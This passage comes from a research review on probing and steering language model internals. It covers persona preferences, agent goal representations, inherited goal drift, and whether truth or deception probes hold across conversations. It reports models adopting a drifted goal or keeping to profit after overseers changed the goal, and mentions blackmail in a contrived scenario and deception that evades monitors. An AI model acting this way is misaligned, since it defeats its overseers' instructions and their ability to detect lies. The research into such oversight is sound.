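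They also point out that they trained the probe without a persona prompt and that it transferred to the fine-tuned Llama characters, which had no persona prompt either. In another experiment, the prompt stated two conflicting preferences, such as loving mathematics but finding cheese tedious, and the tasks included mathematics problems about cheese. The prompt did not specify which preference should take priority, but the changes in the probe's scores still correlated with the model's choices at 0.88.

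These replies rule out a general tendency to follow the persona prompt. They are weaker against the idea that the vector marks whichever task the model represents as expected of it. A vector like that would also apply to individual tasks, respond to steering and exist without a persona prompt, since an assistant also has expectations to meet. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on instruction following or on how much a task stands out in its context.

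### Is there one set of preferences underneath?

Some writers describe personas as masks worn by a single underlying agent, which they call the Shoggoth after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. If that agent had its own preferences, every probe might pick up traces of them. Gilg and colleagues looked for these traces in the part of each probe's predictions that neither the training persona nor the test persona could explain. If the underlying agent were the default assistant, this remainder should have resembled the assistant's utilities more than any other persona's.

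It resembled the mathematician's most. The assistant came second, but Aura and the strategist were too close behind to distinguish from it. The researchers found no clear set of preferences common to all the personas. However, they compared only seven sets of utilities, so the comparison could miss an underlying agent whose preferences resembled none of them.

### What an agent represents about its goal

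Choosing between two tasks takes one step, but pursuing a goal requires an agent to track its situation and plan several moves ahead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model received a text drawing of a grid showing walls, its own position and a goal, and chose one move at a time. It made optimal moves 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 percent on the largest.

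Arghal and colleagues mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance. This only partly tests equivariance. A rotated grid calls for rotated moves, but the model could perform equally well on average without making matching moves in each pair of grids. An irrelevant object did affect its behaviour. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time. They suggest that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

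They then tried to decode the grid from the activations just before the model began its written reasoning. A probe received these activations and a cell's coordinates, and predicted what the cell contained. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe got 39 percent right and a small neural network got 76 percent, so most of the readable information was not encoded linearly. The small network's estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids, but walls were harder to recover.

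After the model had reasoned, the network's accuracy on cells fell from about 75 to 60 percent, while a decoder of the model's plan improved from 41.5 to 66.5 percent accuracy at predicting the next move. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative, although the decoder got all five moves right only 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing. The researchers interpret this as a shift from representing the surroundings and a longer plan to selecting the next action. The model could still retrieve the map through attention, because the drawing remained in its context.

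An agent can also pursue its goal sensibly using a mistaken map. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues therefore attribute many mistakes to inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some of these moves must match the decoded grid by chance. In open space, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to a goal diagonal from it, so even a badly decoded map would make many wrong moves look right.

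The patching results also leave the role of the decoded map uncertain. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in a copy of the grid and transplanted activations between the two versions. The model's move never changed in 456 runs that patched a single layer, but it did change when they patched every layer at once. So the information that determined the move was not confined to any of the three layers they tested separately.

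### The belief–action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) continued this work with the same model. They asked whether an agent's mistakes come from false beliefs about its situation, unsuitable preferences, or a failure to act on what it represents. They analysed 3,194 decisions in one 9-by-9 grid, where the model had to fetch a key and open a door before reaching the goal.

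Probes supplied a probability for each possible state of the game. The researchers then inferred how much the model valued each state by fitting values to the moves it made, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. With s for the state, a for the chosen action and g(s, a) for the value of the state that action leads to, the belief–action gap is

R = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

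where E is the average over the decoded probabilities and a′ runs over the four possible actions. The gap is 0 if the model chose the best action given its decoded belief. A second quantity, I, measures how much more value the agent could expect if it knew the true state before choosing. The sum of R and I is the total expected regret.

| Quantity | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | New states, before reasoning | New states, after |
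|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

After reasoning, the gap was smaller, but the decoded belief was less precise. On new states, the probe's top prediction was within one step of the agent's true position in 95.5 percent of cases before reasoning and 60.8 percent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

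However, a less precise belief can shrink the gap by itself. Suppose the agent is in one of two places. In the first, going left is worth 1 and going right 0, and in the second the values are reversed. The agent goes right. If the probe gives the first place a probability of 90 percent, going left has an expected value of 0.9 and going right 0.1, so R is 0.8 and I is 0.1. If the probability drops to 60 percent, R falls to 0.2 and I rises to 0.4, even though the agent's move is the same. The table has the same pattern. On new states, total regret, which combines R and I, fell by only about 4 percent.

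The inferred values are also a weak standard for judging the moves, since they predicted 29.2 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The researchers fitted separate probes and values for the two stages, so part of the difference in R may come from how well each set describes the model.

Asking the model about the grid gives more direct evidence of a gap. Three times, the model walked into a wall but correctly reported in a separate run that the way was blocked. Three cases can't show how common this is, and a direct question may prompt the model to work out something it had not used when choosing its move.

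### When the agent settles on a move

The researchers interrupted the model's written reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, so they could track the decision as it formed. They defined commitment as the point after which the model's preferred move stayed the same. The median decision reached this point about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text also stated a final choice. The forced choice had settled before that statement in nearly all of them, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

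The model's preferences rarely changed at the same time as the accuracy of its beliefs. The researchers examined 682 points at which the preferred move changed, and asked the model six questions about its surroundings before and after each. In only 14 cases did any answer change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Still, the answers modestly improved predictions of when the model was about to switch from a good choice to a bad one.

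The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning text stating that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move in 62.5 percent of cases when it was already at least 95 percent confident, and in every case when its confidence was below 70 percent. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the preferred move 9.6 percent of the time.

Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers chose a stretch of up to 12 tokens whose activations accurately indicated how decided the model was. Steering there towards a particular move succeeded 3.6 percent of the time, the same as steering in a random direction. Replacing the whole stretch's activations with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 percent of cases. However, a stretch that indicates how decided the model is may not control which move it favours. The edits also left the earlier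 reasoning text in place, so the model could still draw on it.

### Success and failure on unfamiliar tasks

An agent's goal also provides a standard for judging its progress. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 2 7B's activations to detect whether the model was on course to succeed. They fine-tuned the model for two text simulations: ScienceWorld, where an agent carries out simple experiments, and ALFWorld, where it does household chores. To label each step, they let the model continue from that point several times and averaged the final rewards. They then used a statistical procedure called conformal prediction to set thresholds that limited each type of labelling error to 10 percent.

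The probes were 83 to 100 percent accurate on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task. On unfamiliar kinds, they were 92 to 100 percent accurate through step six and 73 to 80 percent accurate on steps seven to nine. Accuracy in ALFWorld ranged from 60 to 95 percent. The researchers suggest that ScienceWorld gave clearer labels because it rewards partial progress.

Kaur and colleagues trained a separate probe for every step and layer, so this transfer across tasks doesn't show that one direction represents success throughout a task. To test that, they would have to apply a probe from one step unchanged at another, such as the step 3 probe at step 9. The results for late steps may also rest on very few cases, since at step 10 on unfamiliar tasks, the probe for one reported layer scored 50 percent and those for the other three scored 100 percent.

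In ScienceWorld, the model's first reply is always "OK", but the probes were perfectly accurate by the second step, even on unfamiliar tasks. An agent has made little progress by then, so the probes may have partly detected which tasks the model finds easy. Steering towards success at the third step raised performance by 1.1 percent, which suggests the direction has at most a small influence on the outcome.

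### Agents that inherit another agent's goal

Agents often continue work that another model began. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether a history of pursuing the wrong goal affects an agent that takes over. Their study measures only behaviour and does not look inside the models. In a simulated hedge fund, the system prompt told each model to maximise profit, while messages and news pressed it to reduce emissions instead. The researchers measured drift as

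drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total budget

If the whole budget is invested, this equals the share in the wrong stocks.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal, but the newer models stayed almost exactly on course. The newer models then took over a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally increased it, even though they had resisted pressure in their own runs. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

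Models can also be slow to abandon a goal they have pursued themselves. In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after the model had traded for 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

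Most models recovered much better from an inherited history when the task was to order patients in an emergency room than in the trading task. Menon and colleagues think this may be because the choices were simpler. Vague instructions also contributed to drift in the trading task. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only when the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the model already held.

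Some of the drift looks like a failure to act on a goal the model had identified. In the longest test where the goal was scheduled to change from low emissions to profit, most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old stocks. We can't tell from their behaviour whether the inherited history had changed an internal representation of the goal or only how that representation influenced their actions. Qwen3-235B would be a good model for studying this, because it picked up the drift and its weights are public.

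## Can a direction be found that holds across contexts?

Training a probe on several contexts often makes it work better in a new one, but not always. Gilg and colleagues' preference probes predicted an unfamiliar persona's preferences better after training on four personas than on one. Lampinen and colleagues trained a truth probe to withstand opposite day, but its outputs still flipped in later conversations.

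In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) approach the problem more systematically by treating each context as an environment, a term from research on classifiers that must work on data unlike their training data. An environment can be a prompt style, a data source or the social group that a statement is about. As with the truth probes, a direction may fail in a new environment because it tracks a surface cue or because the model encodes the concept differently there. Looking for one direction that works equally well in every environment can fix the first problem but does not address the second.

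### A shared part and a part for each environment

Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), learns one direction w₀ for all environments and a further direction u_z for each environment z. It keeps u_z perpendicular to w₀, so that the two don't duplicate each other, and scales both to length 1. For an activation h from environment z, the predicted probability that the concept is present is

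P(concept) = σ( w₀ · h + u_z · h + b )

where b is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Training can combine three losses. The joint loss penalises wrong predictions from the whole formula. The environment signal loss penalises wrong predictions from u_z alone, which keeps the environment directions informative. An optional invariance penalty applies only to the shared direction and makes its errors more similar across environments, for instance by penalising their variance.

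After training, the result can be used in two modes. The shared mode drops u_z and needs no information about the environment. The combined mode uses both directions, so it requires knowing which environment the text belongs to.

### Results under shift

The researchers tested three concepts in four fairly small models. For grammatical number (whether a subject is singular or plural), the environments were simple and complex subjects. For refusal, the probe had to detect harmful requests, and the environments were direct requests and requests disguised by role-play or similar framing. For toxicity, the environments were eight social groups.

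The number and refusal experiments used training data in which the environment almost determined the label. For number, 95 percent of singular subjects were simple and 95 percent of plural subjects were complex. A probe that detected only complexity would therefore score 95 percent on similar data, 50 percent on balanced data and 5 percent if the pattern were reversed. The table shows accuracy in percent. The invariant probe is a single direction trained with a penalty on the variance of its errors.

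| Concept, model and test data | Ordinary probe | Invariant probe | CARE, shared | CARE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2: as in training | 93.2 | 93.6 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Number, GPT-2: balanced | 56.6 | 58.5 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Number, GPT-2: reversed | 19.2 | 22.3 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| Number, Ministral 3B: as in training | 92.9 | 92.6 | 99.0 | 93.3 |
| Number, Ministral 3B: balanced | 50.5 | 50.6 | 89.7 | 50.0 |
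| Number, Ministral 3B: reversed | 7.2 | 7.8 | 79.4 | 6.1 |
| Refusal, Gemma 2B: as in training | 94.5 | 94.5 | 91.0 | 96.7 |
| Refusal, Gemma 2B: balanced | 70.8 | 71.1 | 86.8 | 70.4 |
| Refusal, Gemma 2B: reversed | 46.5 | 47.0 | 81.5 | 43.4 |

On Ministral, the ordinary and invariant probes mostly detected complexity. The combined mode did too, so its environment directions had evidently learned the false cue. Only the shared direction remained accurate. It did much worse on refusal in Qwen2.5 7B, scoring 44.5 or 51.5 percent on reversed data, depending on the layer. That was better than every other method but no better than guessing.

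In the toxicity training data, 65 percent of the statements concerned LGBTQ people and 5 percent concerned each of seven other groups. On Ministral, the shared direction scored 87.2 percent on the same mixture and an average of 79.0 percent when one of the other groups dominated. The best alternative scored 80.5 and 75.6 percent, respectively. Karlekar and colleagues then tested five groups that were absent from training, such as Muslims and Native Americans. The shared direction had the highest average accuracy in all three combinations of model and layer, and was the best method in 11 of the 15 comparisons.

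They also applied the refusal probes to 400 requests from WildGuard, a dataset they had not used in training. The shared direction scored 79.7 percent on Gemma 2B, compared with 66.5 percent for the best alternative. On Qwen its lead was only 3 or 4 points.

One robustness check raises doubts about why CARE works. The researchers randomly flipped some of the environment labels before training on grammatical number. With half the labels flipped, the labels carry no information about complexity, yet the shared direction still scored 75.0 percent on reversed data for Ministral, compared with 77.6 percent with correct labels. For GPT-2, the score rose from 83.5 to 88.0 percent. Most of CARE's advantage in this test therefore can't come from knowing the environments. Fitting two directions together may be enough, if one captures the false cue so that the other contains less of it.

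### What a single invariant direction gives up

The earlier results on negation show what is at stake. If plain and negated sentences are the environments, the general truth direction g is the shared part, and q, which changes sign between them, is the environment's part. With the squared lengths used earlier for layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B (0.10 for g and 0.38 for q), the margins are:

shared direction only: 2|g| = 0.63
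with the right environment: 2(|g| + |q|) = 1.86
with the wrong environment: 2(|g| − |q|) = −0.60

The invariant direction g works for both kinds of sentence but loses much of the signal. Adding the environment's direction roughly triples the margin. If noise is equal in all directions, it would also grow by a factor of about 1.4, so the margin relative to noise would only about double. The reading also flips if a monitor misidentifies the environment.

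Karlekar and colleagues studied this dilemma with artificial data. They specified how each environment encoded a concept, used real GPT-2 activations as noise, and again reversed the link between environment and label at test time. The table gives accuracy in percent. Both the invariant probe and CARE used the variance penalty.

| How the environments encode the concept | Ordinary probe | Invariant probe | CARE, combined |
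|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Shared direction plus separate parts | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Separate parts partly oppose the shared direction | 95.8 | 95.8 | 99.7 |
| Conflicting directions, nothing useful shared | 54.1 | 57.7 | 96.4 |

When the environments conflict, no single direction can work in all of them. Forcing invariance can also worsen performance when a useful shared direction exists. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for one classifier that is optimal in every environment, scored 74.3 percent in the third case, well below the ordinary probe.

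To find out which case applies, the researchers propose swapping the environment directions so that each example gets the wrong one. If accuracy stays the same, it comes from the shared direction. If accuracy drops, the environment directions carry information about the concept. On the artificial data, the drop was close to zero in the first case and large in the last two. The test requires labelled examples, so it can help someone design a monitor but can't correct one during a live conversation.

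Language models appear to have both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, to detect five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 (chance is 0.5) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. They then removed four of these general directions from the activations and could still find directions that detected truth in one domain but did little better than chance elsewhere.

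A jointly trained probe can combine several separate directions, so a stricter test of whether a general direction exists would be to leave one domain out of training, as Karlekar and colleagues did with social groups.

Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56 percent of the variation in how well a probe transferred. The figure rose to 98 percent when they weighted each direction by how much the test activations varied along it. Two probes can point in very different directions and still give similar scores if they differ only where the activations barely vary. However, calculating the weighted cosine requires a probe trained in the new domain, so researchers can't use it to predict a failure in a context without labels.

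### Correcting the activations instead

Another option is to keep the original probe and undo the effect of the context. If a new context moves an activation from h to h + φ, the probe's score changes by w · φ. If φ were the same for every activation, subtracting it from each one would restore the original scores.

Hu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the movements of roughly 1,000 individual words. In all 23 base models, the leading component explained only 7 to 15 percent of the variance, so no single direction accounted for most of the variation in how the words moved.

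This figure must describe variation around the average movement, because the words moved within about 38 to 50 degrees of their average direction. If the words move similar distances, that direction accounts for roughly 40 to 60 percent of the squared movement. A developer could remove this part without labels by subtracting the average difference between activations in the two contexts. This would mainly help a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold, because the subtraction doesn't change the margin between two answers.

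The remaining movement depends on the word, but it follows a pattern that different models share. Hu and colleagues used movements in Qwen2.5 7B to help predict those in three other models. For each word they had left out, the prediction was a weighted average of the movements of other words:

predicted φ = Σ sⱼφⱼ / Σ |sⱼ|

Here φⱼ is the movement of word j in the target model, and sⱼ measures how similarly word j and the left-out word moved in Qwen. The predictions were better than chance for both the distance and direction of movement, whereas shuffled weights gave results near zero. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also tended to have a pattern of movement closer to that of Qwen2.5 32B (correlation 0.78).

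In principle, researchers could map how context moves many statements in one model and use the map to correct readings in another. But the weights depend on how the left-out word moved in Qwen, so the method transfers a known movement from one model to another and can't predict that movement from the neutral context alone. Hu and colleagues also did not test whether such a correction improves a probe. A probe detects only movement along w, and a prediction that is good overall could still be wrong in that direction.

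### Features that affect the answer

A direction that merely correlates with a concept in the training data may not correlate with it in other contexts. Huang, Tao and colleagues therefore looked for features that the model uses to produce its answer in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They tested whether these features could predict if Llama 3 8B would answer correctly after the context changed.

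In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two bounds. A systematic procedure has to check whether the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one. The researchers searched for a small subspace of the model's activations that carries this intermediate result. They adjusted the subspace until swapping its contents between pairs of prompts changed the answers as they would change under this procedure.

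Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses this subspace to check the model's answers to new prompts. It copies the contents of the subspace from the new prompt into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model computed the intermediate result properly, its output in each of these prompts should match its original answer to the new prompt. A mismatch suggests that the model did not use its usual procedure to reach the original answer, which is then more likely to be wrong.

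The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether an answer is correct. Both probes are linear classifiers trained on correct and incorrect answers, but one uses the last token of the prompt and the other uses the causal features.

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal features | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, no change | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
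| Price ranges, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Tracking names in a sentence, no change | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.999 |
| Tracking names, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Multiple choice, no change | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

Simulation was the best method in 8 of 10 tests with a changed context. Reading causal features instead of the last token also helped the ordinary probe, though less. It improved the probe's score in 6 tests and made almost no difference in the other 4. Most of simulation's advantage therefore comes from rerunning the model with the copied features, not from choosing better features to read.

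This approach requires a known procedure for the task. Huang and colleagues note that a partial one can be enough, such as the shared format of multiple-choice questions. But no one has identified the steps a model takes to answer a question about chakras. Simulation also requires several extra runs of the model for every prediction, which would be a lot of computation for a monitor that reads every message.

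### The best direction for reading is not the best for steering

In the tests of CARE, some directions that identified a concept poorly still worked well for changing it. On Ministral's reversed data, the difference between the average activations of plural and singular subjects classified only 6 percent of the subjects correctly. But when Karlekar and colleagues replaced each activation's component along that direction with the component from a sentence of the opposite number, the model came to prefer the wrong verb form, with the right form only 0.27 times as probable as the wrong one. After the same intervention along the ordinary probe's direction, the right form was still 57.9 times as probable as the wrong one.

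Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined this difference in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They constructed a continuous family of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along Δ. As λ gets smaller, w gives less weight to directions with a lot of irrelevant variation.

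The best direction can differ between the two uses, as an example with two dimensions shows. Suppose the group averages differ by 2 in each dimension, and the variance within each group is 16 in the first dimension and 1 in the second. With λ at 0, w is proportional to (0.125, 2), so the probe gives little weight to the noisy first dimension and has an AUROC of about 0.93. The mean difference, (2, 2), weights both dimensions equally and has an AUROC of only about 0.75. But if later layers respond to both dimensions, a push along the probe's direction leaves out nearly half of the difference between the group averages, because it barely changes the first dimension.

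Sadeghi and Becker compared steering directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe and the best steering direction differed in all three models. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's steering effect. The ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

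The size of the gap depends on the concept. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered better than either. Much of that improvement disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for the probe and the steering test.

Ying and colleagues found a similar split between general and specific truth directions. Steering along the specific ones made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one made it slightly worse. A direction that identifies true statements well in many domains may therefore have little to do with how the model produces true answers.

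The mean difference has a weakness too, because it picks up anything else that differs between the groups. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, showed this by taking about 90 percent of a concept's examples from one topic. The mean-difference steering vector then pointed mostly towards the topic, and its score fell by 46 percent. Their remedy keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions in which activations vary more for the target concept than for other concepts. With this correction, the score fell by 12 percent.

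### Tests over conversations

Neither these methods for finding or correcting readings nor Temporal Feature Analysis has been tested on a long conversation. CARE reads the last token of single prompts, Hu and colleagues used one-sentence templates, and Sadeghi and Becker used short texts. Huang and colleagues came closest, by lengthening the prompts. In that test, one version of simulation scored 0.860, while the model's confidence in the words of its answer scored 0.931.

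The tests over many turns concern steering. Xenos and colleagues steered a model through 20-turn conversations with their corrected vector, which kept a joint score for concept and fluency of 80 percent while other steering methods drifted. *DIAL* (2026) describes a steering method trained on single replies, which weakened over ten turns to an overall score of 0.75. When the researchers added earlier turns to half of the training requests, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, but training took about three times as much compute. These results show that steering can keep its effect on behaviour during a conversation, but they don't show that a measurement along the same direction keeps its meaning.

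Researchers could test CARE on this with existing materials. They could train on four environments (ordinary questions, opposite day, the consciousness conversation and the debate between two chatbots), then apply the shared direction unchanged after the chakras conversation. Lampinen and colleagues' questions already have balanced labels, so the environment would not indicate the answer the way it did for grammatical number.

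## What can internal readings show about whether a system's policy is consistent?

An overseer usually wants to know about a model's policy, but a direction describes only the model's activations, even if it keeps its meaning in every conversation. Inferring consistent behavior from a steady reading, or inconsistent behavior from a flipped one, requires further assumptions, and experiments have already found exceptions to several of them.

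### From a steady reading to a consistent policy

Suppose a truth probe gives the same readings on short questions and in long conversations. To conclude that the model's answers will be consistent too, an overseer needs four premises:

1. The probe measures what the model treats as true, and not something that usually accompanies it.
2. What the probe measures drives the model's answers.
3. The contexts that researchers tested cover the ones in which people will use the model.
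4. Nothing else in the model overrides what the probe measures.

The first premise depends on construct validity, meaning that a measure captures the concept it is named for. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a direction can match a concept in some contexts but not in others. They cite a possible reason from a 2025 paper by Ravfogel and colleagues. Its experiments on artificial data suggest that a truth direction can emerge just because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A direction learned this way might partly track how well a statement fits the surrounding text. That is nearly the same as truth in an encyclopedia, but it may not be after several turns of mystical conversation.

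Preference probes have a similar problem. Gilg and colleagues left out one of their five task sources at a time and repeated the procedure. Without Alpaca, a dataset of instructions, the utilities they inferred for the remaining tasks barely changed (correlation 0.931 with the originals), but the cosine between the original and new probe directions was only 0.705, an angle of about 45 degrees. They also found several perpendicular directions that predict preferences on familiar kinds of task. Accurate predictions therefore don't show which direction the model uses, and directions that agree on familiar tasks may disagree in a new context.

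A probe's accuracy is also poor evidence that its direction drives behaviour. The preference probe was more accurate on Qwen than on Gemma, yet steering along its direction changed Gemma's choices far more.

A probe can even measure the right thing, and that thing can influence the answer, while the policy reverses. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let d be +1 when the situation calls for honesty and −1 when it calls for deception. A model that follows both has

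verdict = τ × d

In Jayabahu's game, d is +1 with an ally and −1 with a rival. A perfect probe for τ gives the same reading in both cases, but the model gives opposite answers. Steering along τ in the direction that makes the model call a statement true when d is +1 also makes it call the statement false when d is −1. To predict the answer, a monitor would have to read both τ and d.

A steady reading is still some evidence of consistency, but its strength depends on how often inconsistent models also produce steady readings. In a hypothetical group of 100 consistent and 100 inconsistent models, suppose 90 of the consistent models and 60 of the inconsistent ones give steady readings. Of the 150 models with steady readings, 60 percent are consistent, only slightly more than the 50 percent in the whole group. Of the 50 models with flipped readings, only 10 are consistent. A flip looks like stronger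 evidence here, but only because the example assumes that readings rarely flip in consistent models.

### From a flipped reading to an inconsistent policy

After the chakras conversation, Gemma's truth readings and its answers both flipped. This could happen if the model follows a single rule of answering as the character in the conversation would. Under that rule, its answers change whenever the character changes, and the readings from a probe for anything that depends on the character should change too. With the evil persona, a preference probe that kept giving the assistant's scores would have been wrong.

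By itself, this defence would make every model with frozen weights consistent, because each applies one mapping to all inputs. Even "be honest unless nobody is checking" is a single rule. A more useful test is whether the rule responds only to changes that ought to matter. On opposite day the user has asked for wrong answers, so a model that consistently follows instructions should give them. A conversation about chakras does not change the facts about chakras, so Gemma's policy on them is inconsistent if we take the later questions at face value. That verdict depends on Gemma's answers and a judgement about which changes should matter, so it would be the same without probing the model.

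The flipped probe may meanwhile be wrong about the facts and right about what the model will say. Imagine a probe that picks an answer to each yes/no question and always picks the one the model would give. If the model answers a share A of the questions correctly, the probe's accuracy is

scored against the facts: A
scored against the model's answers: 1

Gemma's answers to the chakras questions went from mostly right to all wrong. The imaginary probe would predict those answers perfectly throughout, so its factual accuracy would fall with Gemma's. A probe that always picked the true answer would match Gemma's answers on only a share A of the questions. When A is close to 1, as it is for general questions, the two probes are almost impossible to tell apart, so researchers need contexts in which the model answers wrongly. A negative total margin doesn't show which answer the real probe favoured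 on each question, so the real probe may not match either of these two.

Such a flip is a failure for an overseer who wants a lie detector, because the reading changes along with the statement it is supposed to check. Haralambiev's 2026 paper, *Why safety probes catch liars but miss fanatics*, describes the problem in its title. Gilg and colleagues add that developers inevitably train deception probes on a limited range of personas, while real deception might come from a persona far outside that range.

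### Role play, a selected persona or a changed belief

Lampinen and colleagues favour an account based on role play, following a 2023 paper by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds. On this account, the representations reorganise to suit the part the model is currently playing, while its underlying knowledge stays the same. Their best evidence is the script in which Gemma's readings swung back and forth as it played both sides of an argument. They also point out that replaying another model's words had much the same effect as a live conversation, so the change can happen even when the model did not produce the words itself. This second argument is weaker because, if reading a text can change a belief, it could do so whoever wrote the text.

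The persona selection model (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives training a larger role. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) calls it a useful framework for viewing training as a question about what sort of assistant the model should be. If training settles on a default character, we would expect the language model to return to it when a conversation stops calling for another, as Qwen did on the Assistant Axis after a few practical questions. The persona selection model offers less explanation of why a truth reading should move with the character.

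Developers who remove examples of a bad behaviour from fine-tuning data often find that the behaviour appears anyway. Engels and Nanda treat persona selection, the idea that training selects a whole character, as one of seven possible explanations. For two such traits in Google's Gemini, blackmail in a contrived scenario and confusion about the date, they traced the cause largely to the model that had written the training answers. Having a different model answer a small set of prompts removed the traits, but dropping those prompts did not. Traits can evidently spread beyond the examples that show them openly. Persona selection would explain this, but so would other hypotheses on their list.

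Gemma's beliefs may also have changed, at least while the conversation remained in its context. It didn't just say "yes" to everything, so its answers had some of the coherence of a belief, but a well-played character would be equally coherent. A better test would give the model a task unrelated to the role, such as checking a medical leaflet for errors after the chakras conversation. The conversation should affect its corrections if its beliefs changed, but not if it was only playing a role within that conversation.

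Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that probes can settle whether a model's beliefs have changed. Their 2024 paper, *Still no lie detector for language models*, examines how probes fail to identify those beliefs faithfully. If they are right, neither a flipped reading nor a steady one can establish whether a model kept its belief while playing a role. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing, and therefore the reading.

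If consistency is defined by outputs, it doesn't matter which account is right. But the accounts make different predictions about untested contexts. If a role caused the change, the change should disappear when the role ends, whereas a changed belief should persist until the model is given a reason to drop it. The turn in which Gemma criticised its earlier claims doesn't show which account is right, because it only partly corrected the readings and gave the model both a new role and reasons to change its mind.

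### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Earlier turns in a conversation often contain information that the model ought to use. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) measured how much these turns change a model's answers, using 180 conversations from a commercial collection and the public dataset PRISM. GPT-5.4 mini answered the last user message in each conversation three times: with all the earlier turns, with none of them, and with a summary of them in at most 160 words. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the answers differed in a way that could change what the user does. A different recommendation counted, but a different tone or level of detail did not.

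Answers given with the conversation differed materially from answers given without it in an estimated 44.7 percent of cases (95 percent interval 33.8 to 56.1). The answers that drew on the conversation were better by an average of 0.49 points on a scale from 0 to 4, scoring higher in 36.2 percent of cases and lower in 6.0 percent. A user who set a budget three turns earlier wants the model to take it into account, so a model whose answers never changed with the conversation would be worse.

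Some of the 44.7 percent must be due to chance, because each condition produced only one answer per case and a model can recommend different things when asked twice. Summaries closed nearly all of the gap in quality, leaving 0.01 points, but 30.8 percent of the answers still differed materially from those given with the full conversation. If two answers to the same full conversation would differ no more often than that, chance explains at most 30.8 points and the missing context explains at least the remaining 13.9. Tannenbaum works for the company Aiso, and no human judges checked the ratings.

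Random text, by contrast, should change nothing. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks and asked eight models to answer, mostly with reasoning switched off. They compared each question's rate of correct answers with and without the added text, and defined instability as

instability = average over questions of | rate with text − rate without text |

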